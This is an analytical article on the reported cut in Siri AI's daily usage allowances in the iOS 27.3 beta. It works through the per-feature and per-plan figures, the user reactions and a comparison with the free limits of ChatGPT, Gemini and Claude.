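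iMore reported the cut on the morning of 2 December, and in the afternoon Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, gave the same two figures on Cult of Mac. A day later the story was in the Indonesian press. Jumali (2026), in *Kuota Siri AI Dikabarkan Anjlok 94 Persen di iOS 27.3*, relayed AppleInsider's report and cautioned that the numbers were not final, because Apple had not announced any.

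A cut from 320 to 20 is 93.75%, which AppleInsider truncated to 93% and the others rounded up to 94%.

These articles rely on very few people. Marteklas took the numbers from the Reddit poster, while iMore and Jumali credit pdfu. The Reddit poster and pdfu found the figure of 20 in different ways, but it is less clear how either arrived at 320, or whether one took it from the other. The figure of 320 is therefore less well supported than 20, and the percentage cut depends equally on both.

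### The cut for each feature

The headlines were about Siri AI, but Marteklas's figures show that it did not have the largest cut.

| Feature group | Units per device per day in 27.2 | In the 27.3 beta | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 93.75% |
| Image Playground and photo edits | 120 | 10 | 91.7% |
| Cloud models in Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 96.4% |

Marteklas gives no 27.2 figure for outside apps that use Apple's server models, which get five units in the beta.

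The three cuts differ more than their percentages suggest, because all three percentages are close to 100. The new limit is a twelfth of the old one for photo editing, a sixteenth for talking to Siri, and one twenty-eighth for using the cloud models in Shortcuts. Shortcuts used to have a higher limit than the image tools and now has half theirs. Apple seems to have set each new limit separately, since it did not divide the old ones by the same number.

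Apple hasn't said why Shortcuts would lose the most. One likely reason is that a shortcut can run on a timer with nobody present. A shortcut that calls the cloud model every ten minutes makes 144 calls a day, almost the old limit, and a few thousand people doing this could keep a lot of servers busy. With five units a day, the same shortcut could run about once every five hours.

### What each plan leaves

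According to Marteklas, every user had 320 units per device in 27.2. In the beta, the total depends on the iCloud+ plan. Marteklas and Jumali give the same sizes for the shared pool, which is added to the 20 units on each device. The table shows the calculated totals for one device and for three, such as an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac.

| Plan | Shared pool | One device (320 before) | Change | Three devices (960 before) | Change |
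|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or 50GB | 0 | 20 | −93.75% | 60 | −93.75% |
| 200GB | 20 | 40 | −87.5% | 80 | −91.7% |
| 2TB | 80 | 100 | −68.75% | 140 | −85.4% |
| 6TB | 180 | 200 | −37.5% | 240 | −75% |
| 12TB | 380 | 400 | +25% | 440 | −54.2% |

The only gain is in the bottom row, where a 12TB subscriber with a single device would go from 320 units to 400, so AppleInsider's "across the board" has an exception. With a second device, the same subscriber would drop from 640 units to 420, a cut of about a third. A subscriber gains only if the pool is larger than 300 units per device, and no pool is large enough for two devices.

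For one device, only the 12TB plan would restore the 320 units that were free in iOS 27.2. The 6TB plan's limit is 200. The 12TB plan costs $59.99 a month in the US, or about $720 a year, though that also pays for the storage.

The totals that IT之家 reported for the 2TB plan suggest that Apple's multipliers apply to the other features in the same way. If so, a 12TB subscriber with one device would have 200 units for images, up from 120. Shortcuts would have 100 units, down from 140, and no plan would restore the old limit.

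None of the paid rows applies to Siri AI in places where iCloud+ doesn't raise the limit, including the European Union. Marteklas gives the example of a household with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac that pays just under 50 złoty a month for 2TB and falls from 960 units to 140. But in Poland, only the Mac in that household can run Siri AI, and the subscription adds nothing to its allowance. If the beta's figures apply there at all, the household falls from 320 units to 20. Marteklas does say that the limits are mostly a curiosity in Poland for now, since the new Siri has not reached phones there.

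### Why "five times" becomes 2.3 times

With three devices, the free total is 60 units. The 2TB plan, advertised as up to five times the standard limit, gives a total of 140, which is only 2.3 times as much because the pool does not grow with the number of devices.

The same arithmetic works for any household. If Apple's multiplier is *m* and the plan covers *n* devices, the real increase over the free total is

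1 + (*m* − 1) ÷ *n*

With one device, this equals *m*, the advertised number. On the 2TB plan, it is 1 + 4 ÷ 3, or 2.3, with three devices and 1.7 with six, such as one iPhone for each member of a family of six.

The size of the cut changes with the number of devices too. For a pool of *P* units, it is

93.75% − *P* ÷ (320 × *n*)

The second term is the share of the old total that the subscription restores, and it shrinks as the household adds devices. The family of six on the 2TB plan falls from 1,920 units to 200, a cut of 89.6%. A large family with several devices each would lose close to 94% on any plan, though it would pay the same for that plan as a person living alone.

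These totals count units on every device equally, though they often aren't equally useful. Many people who own three devices talk to Siri almost entirely on one of them. In 27.2, 640 of their 960 units sat unused on the iPad and the Mac. In the beta, the iPhone can use its own 20 units and then, as Jumali points out, the whole pool if nobody else has touched it. On the 2TB plan, such a person goes from 320 usable units to 100, a cut of 68.75% rather than 85.4%. The shared pool therefore suits people who concentrate their use on one device better than those who spread it evenly, who lose more.

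### How far the figures fit Apple's multipliers

For one device, the reported pools match the multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 20 in the table Apple published in November. Adding 20 units to each pool gives 40, 100, 200 and 400, which are those multiples of 20.

The exact match is weak evidence on its own, because anyone who knew the free allowance and had Apple's table could have calculated the four pools without looking at the beta. Figures worked out by multiplication would be certain to match. The Reddit poster may have calculated some of the rows this way, since the log of one Mac would normally show only the plan its owner pays for. Code is more likely to list all the plans, and Jumali attributes the pool figures to pdfu, who read the code. If pdfu found four separate pool sizes there, the match is evidence that the numbers belong to Apple's scheme.

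The match also doesn't show that the free allowance is 20. If the allowance were 50, pools of 50, 200, 450 and 950 would fit Apple's table equally well. As in November, the evidence for 20 is the code and the logs.

Apple's multipliers compare paying and free users of iOS 27.3 and don't cover 27.2, so they can't support the figure of 320, which needs separate evidence.

### Whether Apple ever promised 320

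Apple never advertised an allowance of 320. MacTech (2026) found that the September footnote on daily limits also appeared in the announcement of the new Apple Watches, again without a number. Apple's support page that month promised "enhanced access" to the features that use its servers, with limits to follow, which suggested that the first months would be more generous than later ones.

Nobody bought an iPhone because Apple had offered 320 requests a day. The number seems to have been a technical limit to prevent abuse, and its size fits this explanation. Over 16 waking hours, a device on 27.2 could use 20 units an hour, as many as the beta allows in a day. Marteklas, who thinks the cut is absurd, says 320 was more than enough for most purposes.

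There is some evidence that a limit existed before the iOS 27.3 beta. In Apple Developer Forums' *Posts under Machine Learning & AI topic*, a user complains that Private Cloud Compute has been refusing requests. The reason given in the system log is a rate limit on the user's device. The user writes that this began when iOS 27 became public and had never happened on the iOS 27 beta. Apple's September texts had left it unclear whether limits already applied, but at least one device seems to have reached one soon after launch.

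The same user bought the largest iCloud storage plan hoping for a higher limit and saw no change. This fits Marteklas's statement that every user of 27.2 had the same limit. It also fits the support text that Hackett quoted in November, in which Apple says that increased access for subscribers begins with 27.3.

The post doesn't confirm the figure, however. Its writer asks how many requests the limit allows and whether it applies per day or per second. The log shows one refusal at 10:51 and another at 11:23, when the device was relying on refusals it had stored earlier. If both come from the same morning, the block probably lasted much longer than a few seconds, which would fit a daily limit but could also fit an hourly one. The forum is for developers, whose programs can send requests far faster than a person can speak, so this user could easily have reached even a limit of 320.

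The new limits look more like product allowances, since they are small enough for customers to notice, they differ by feature, and Apple sells multiples of them. If 320 was a safety limit and 20 is a free allowance, then 20 is Apple's first offer rather than a reduction of an earlier one, though it is far below what the servers had been accepting. Chawake's and Marteklas's figures still correctly describe what a device could do before and after the change, but they aren't evidence that Apple broke a promise.

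### Whether both versions count the same unit

A percentage cut makes sense only if the two numbers count the same thing. In the beta, a unit is one trip to Private Cloud Compute, and a single question can take two or three. The December coverage is imprecise about what the numbers count. Chawake called the 20 "tokens" on 27 November, then called both figures requests on 2 December. iMore and Jumali also write of requests. Marteklas writes that a user of 27.2 could send 320 queries, while a user of the beta gets 20 units, and she explains that the new units do not simply correspond to messages sent.

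She may only have been varying her wording. But if she meant the difference literally, and the old limit counted whole questions, the cut is deeper than reported. At two units per question, 320 questions would use 640 of the new units, so a limit of 20 would be a 96.9% cut. At three units per question, the cut would be 97.9%.

The cut could also be smaller than reported. The old counter might have included server trips that the new one leaves out, such as those for everyday requests. Apple may also switch on the refund system that pdfu found in the beta, which would deduct less for simple requests. If either change made one new unit cover as much use as two old ones, the new limit of 20 would equal 40 old units, and the cut would be 87.5%. If one new unit covered as much as four old ones, the cut would be 75%.

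There would be no cut only if one unit in the beta covered as much as 16 units in 27.2, which is very hard to believe of a unit that is used up in a single trip to the servers. The simplest and likeliest explanation is that both versions count trips. The forum user's log supports this, because the limit there applied to individual requests to Private Cloud Compute, although the log may concern a different ceiling from the 320. The cut may therefore not be exactly 93.75%, but it is very large under any reasonable conversion between the units.

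Apple says its limits can vary with demand. Jumali describes the old limit as "up to" 320, which would allow for lower figures on busy days. Changes in demand could explain a moderate gap between readings taken at different times, but are unlikely to explain a sixteenfold one. The clearest test would be to run one device on 27.2 and another on the 27.3 beta on the same day, with accounts in the same country, and count how many trips each can make.

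### The limit and the loss

Chawake's headline gives the cut as "up to" 94%. The "up to" matters because the reported cut is to the most a device can use in a day, so what a person loses depends on how much of the old limit they were using. The following figures are for one device without a paid plan that raises the limit.

| Units used per day in 27.2 | Units available in the beta | Use lost |
|---|---|---|
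| 10 | 10 | None |
| 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 320 | 20 | 93.75% |

Only a person who used all 320 units would have their usage cut by the full 93.75%. Someone who asked five questions a day at two units each would not notice the change. If they asked 20 a day, half would go unanswered or have to wait until midnight, and the practical effect would be the same if the old limit had been 3,000 instead of 320.

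The person who uses 40 units a day could keep that usage on the 200GB plan, which provides exactly 40 units on one device for $2.99 a month. The first table shows that plan as an 87.5% cut, which is correct but would matter only to somebody who had been using far more than 40 units.

Apple has not published how many units people use on a typical day, so nobody outside the company can say how many people the new limit would affect. Past use may also be a poor guide, because people who got the new Siri in September were still learning what it could do, and speakers of several languages did not get it until late October. Someone who used eight units a day in November might have used 30 by the spring.

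## How users and commentators reacted in December

Users of r/apple, a Reddit forum about Apple, soon discussed the reported cut. On 2 December, iMore sorted through the discussion and found frustration, complaints that Siri AI works badly, confusion about the limits and a good deal of indifference. iMore warns that the thread is not a representative survey. Only people who follow Apple closely enough to read the forum and had something to say took part. But the comments contain most of the arguments about the cut, and several professional commentators made the same ones.

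### Whether the phone's price includes the AI

One user, Jamie00003, asked, "What are we paying extra for the hardware for at this point?" Another, wl-hung, called metered limits "so un-Apple". iMore notes that these are objections to metering, not evidence of a new charge on the hardware. Both users seem to think that the price of a phone sold with the new Siri should include using it.

The best reply to critics of the limits is that Apple keeps paying to process requests on its servers long after it has sold the phone. Gizchina, which otherwise criticized Apple's handling of the limits, accepted this and said it was fair to charge for heavy use, "since servers aren't free".

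This explains why Apple would not offer unlimited use, but not how much use the price of a phone should cover. Apple has run servers for maps, messages and the old Siri for many years without setting a small daily limit for each customer. A request to a large language model probably costs much more than a text message, so Apple has a reason to treat it differently. It could still have decided that the price of an iPhone covers 50 requests a day, or 100. Apple has not published its cost per request, so outsiders cannot tell which number would be reasonable.

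The "un-Apple" complaint is weaker. Apple has metered online storage since it launched iCloud in 2011, with 5GB free and a monthly fee for more. The AI limits follow the same pattern and use the same plans, except that Apple doesn't tell customers what the AI limits are.

People who bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri have better grounds for complaint than those who bought an iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple promised much of the new Siri in 2024, two years before it first mentioned daily limits, so the iPhone 16 buyers had no warning. The iPhone 18 Pro buyers could have found one in a footnote to the press release, though few people read those before buying a phone.

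### Why limit what the phone can do itself?

A user called rockinadios asked why there are limits on requests that can run on the phone. Simple commands have no limits, since Apple's explanation, as iMore points out, concerns features that use server models.

The question is harder to answer for requests that the phone could attempt but would do less well. Siri AI routes each request automatically, and the user cannot choose where it goes. The owner of an iPhone 17 Pro, which runs the larger of Apple's on-device models, might prefer a rough summary from that model to no summary until midnight. Apple may think that a wrong answer is worse than none, which is reasonable for some requests, such as when to leave for the airport, but less convincing for a summary of a note, which the user can check.

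Another commenter, Solkre, had not known that a limit existed. Apple never published the old limit, and most people would not have reached it. The new limit will be the first they notice, so it will feel like a new restriction rather than a reduction.

### Paying for answers that fail

A user called marniman wrote that a company that meters its AI should "at least make your AI actually work". Several other users reported slow responses or said they had gone back to the classic Siri. iMore treats these as personal accounts because nobody had tested the performance independently, and the accounts do not show how often Siri AI fails.

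Failed requests matter more when the allowance is small. Suppose that a typical request uses two units, that one request in four fails, and that a failed request uses as many units as a successful one. On average, each useful answer then takes about 1.33 attempts (1 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.7 units. The 20 free units would give seven or eight useful answers a day instead of ten, or five if half of all requests failed. With 320 units, a user would still get 80 useful answers at that higher failure rate, and hardly anyone would notice the lost units.

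It is unclear whether Apple counts failed requests. The refund system that pdfu found in the beta is for simple requests and was inactive, but Apple could presumably use something similar for failures. That would address much of marniman's complaint at little cost, if Siri AI could detect them. It could detect a request that timed out, but probably not a confident answer about the wrong restaurant.

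Apple gives reliability as one reason for the limits, so it could also argue that they will make Siri AI work better. If responses are slow because a few people send hundreds of requests at busy hours, capping those people's use would speed up responses for everyone else, though it would not fix wrong answers. This defence is plausible, but nobody outside Apple has shown that crowded servers cause the delays.

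### Whether 20 units a day is too few

iMore took its headline from a comment by AnonHondaBoiz: "I'd be mad about this if I used Siri." Others in the thread said they use Siri mainly for timers and alarms. A user called jugalator doubted that people use it often enough to use up the reported allowances.

These users have a good case for now. The everyday commands they describe don't use any units, so someone who asks Siri for three timers, two alarms and a song would still have all 20 at the end of the day. Gizchina also thought 20 was probably enough for people who mostly use Siri for alarms and music, but found it tight for anyone who had believed Apple's pitch of a smarter assistant.

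Present habits are an unreliable guide to future use because people formed them with the old Siri. They ask for timers because timers were among the few things it did reliably. Apple rebuilt Siri so that people would ask it for more, and iMore observes that a smarter Siri could make the reported allowances "feel a lot smaller". Mahmoud Itani of Macworld, who reached his limit on a paid plan with fairly light use, may be an early example, though he was one person testing a beta. The doubt that many people would reach the limit may therefore be correct in December 2026 but wrong a year later if Siri AI becomes good enough for people to change how they use it.

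Marteklas argues that the limits make this less likely. She thinks Apple should encourage people to try the new assistant as often as possible and make it part of their routine, but has instead given them the best reason to open a competitor's app. She was not surprised, because she thinks Apple has had more stumbles than successes in AI. She cites the 2024 deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone as an earlier example, which led to a cut-down version that kept asking users for permission. OpenAI was reportedly so disappointed that it considered legal action.

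Her argument applies even to people who would never reach the limit. Someone who has heard that Siri AI has limited use, but does not know how much of the limit each question uses, may save it for something important and so never get into the habit of asking.

Whether people would switch to another app depends on what they want to ask. A rival's app answers a question about history or a recipe at least as well, though it takes a few seconds longer to open. It cannot as easily find a hotel booking in an old email and text the address to a friend, because it does not have Siri's access to the rest of the phone. People who use both could ask the rival's app their general questions and keep their 20 units for requests that involve their own messages and files. Their allowance would last much longer and Apple would save on servers, but its customers would get used to going to another company first.

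### Metering a weaker model

People who defend the limits can point out that other AI companies have them too. Viticci accepted this in November, before anyone had published a figure, and wrote that he was not surprised to see Apple follow the rest of the industry. But he found it funny to have to worry about limits on models that are "quite bad compared to literally anything else" at the frontier, and linked in support to a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. He also imagined people begging Apple's John Ternus to reset their Siri AI limits, as they already do with Thibault Sottiaux at OpenAI.

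The argument is about value, not against limits as such, since even a weak model costs money to run. Customers may accept a tight limit on an excellent model because they cannot get the same quality elsewhere for free. If Viticci is right about the quality of Apple's models, Apple cannot count on customers to accept a tight limit for that reason.

A general ranking of models leaves out the main attraction of Siri AI, which is that it can use what is on the phone. With access to the user's email, a mediocre model can find a booking number that even the best model could not find without it. For a hard question about tax law, a better model is more useful. Viticci's criticism therefore applies most to general questions, which are also the easiest to take elsewhere.

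The other common criticism is that Apple hides the free limit. In mid-November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) called the free amount "quite vague". Gizchina later made this its main objection, saying that Apple had promoted Siri AI as a headline feature of iOS 27, then put the full version behind an iCloud upgrade without telling people how much they would get. It added that Samsung, which is building its own private cloud for Galaxy AI features, will have to decide how open to be about such limits.

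### Free limits at ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The help pages of the three best-known AI services show how far Apple is following normal practice.

OpenAI has the most generous rule for ordinary questions. According to its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free users can send unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT*, an Engadget guide to the free version, dates this rule to August 2026. Free users get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna. Creating images, uploading files and analysing data have separate limits, for which OpenAI gives no numbers. When users reach one, ChatGPT tells them when they can try again.

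Siri is mainly a voice assistant, so ChatGPT's limits on speech also matter. In late November, OpenAI listed voice among the features with separate limits. The early December FAQ no longer lists voice, but its wording is loose enough that a limit may still apply. People who want to speak to an assistant may therefore not get unlimited use from ChatGPT either.

OpenAI's offer shows that server costs do not force every company to cap ordinary questions. OpenAI helps cover those costs by showing ads to free users in some countries, and it can make each answer cheaper by changing the model they get.

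Google limits free use of Gemini by how much computing it takes. Under rules Google introduced for adults on 17 May 2026, usage depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google does not express these limits as a number of prompts.

Google used to publish specific limits for free users but later stopped. In September 2025, 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini's daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits* reported that free users could send up to five prompts a day to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, and create or edit up to 100 images a day. A later Google table listed only "Basic access" to Gemini 3.1 Pro for free users, but up to 30 prompts a day for one paid plan and up to 100 for another. Apple's reported 20 units, enough for about ten two-unit questions,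 look less restrictive compared with Google's earlier limit of five prompts a day, but the ten units for images in Apple's beta look very small compared with 100 images a day.

Anthropic does not publish a number for Claude's free message limit. Its *About Free Claude Usage* describes a limit that resets every five hours and allows more or fewer messages depending on demand. Another of its help pages compares a usage limit to a "conversation budget", which long conversations use up faster. SlashGear's *What Is The 5-Hour Limit On Claude's Free Plan* puts the free limit at up to 40 short messages every five hours, but that figure does not come from Anthropic.

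| Service | Free limit on ordinary questions | What uses it up | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None for everyday text | Nothing, short of abuse | Not applicable |
| Gemini | No number published | Computing: complexity, features, length of chat | Every five hours, up to a weekly limit |
| Claude | No number published | Messages, with longer conversations using more | Every five hours |
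| Siri AI in the 27.3 beta | No number published; testers found 20 units per device | Trips to Apple's servers | Around midnight |

Gizchina's complaint about hidden numbers is therefore fair, but it also applies to Google and Anthropic. Their excuse is that a fixed number of messages would mislead people, since one message can take many times as much computing as another. Apple could say the same about a fixed number of questions, because a question may take one trip to the servers or three. It has less excuse for not publishing the number of units. If the testers are right, the beta counts trips, so Apple could list the number allowed on its support page with an example or two.

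A question about a long document uses more of the allowance at Claude or Gemini than a short question does, but with Siri AI each uses one unit if it needs one trip. Apple's system could therefore work well for people who ask a few large questions a day, but it would work badly for people who like to chat.

Siri AI compares less favourably on waiting time. Someone who uses up its free allowance at ten in the morning has to wait about 14 hours, until midnight. The wait is at most five hours with Claude, and also with Gemini unless the user has reached the weekly limit, when it could last days.

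Claude's limit also resets every five hours. If SlashGear's figure is right, a person awake for 16 hours could send 120 short messages over three full periods. Siri AI's 20 units would cover at most 20 requests on one device. "Other services do it too" is true in that they also have limits and keep them vague, but on the reported figures Apple allows far fewer ordinary questions than ChatGPT does, and probably fewer than Claude. Google publishes too little to allow a comparison with Gemini.

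### Later versions of iOS 27.3

By the time people on Reddit were arguing about the figures, Apple had already replaced the beta that testers had examined. The figure of 20 units came from the second beta, released on 16 November. Levytam's *Apple Releases Third Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* (2026) reported that Apple gave developers a third beta on 30 November and public testers the same version a day later. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) described the third beta as close to the final release, which AppleInsider expected later in December.

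On 7 December, Apple put out the release candidate, the version a company intends to ship unless testers find a serious fault. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates [Download]*, gives its build number as 24C65, which testers could compare with the finished update's number to check whether the software is the same. AppleInsider's *RC builds of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 land as full release nears* (2026) called the builds "potentially final".

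By then, no one had reported that Apple had changed the allowances, published a number or commented on the cut. No one seems to have published the limits found in the third beta or the release candidate either. A tester would probably have noticed and reported a return to 320 units, but a smaller change, say from 20 to 30, could easily have gone unreported for a few days.

Even if the release candidate reveals the limit, that figure might not stay accurate for long. The phone has to check with Apple's Token Granting Service whether any of the allowance is left, so Apple may be able to change the limit on its servers without a software update.
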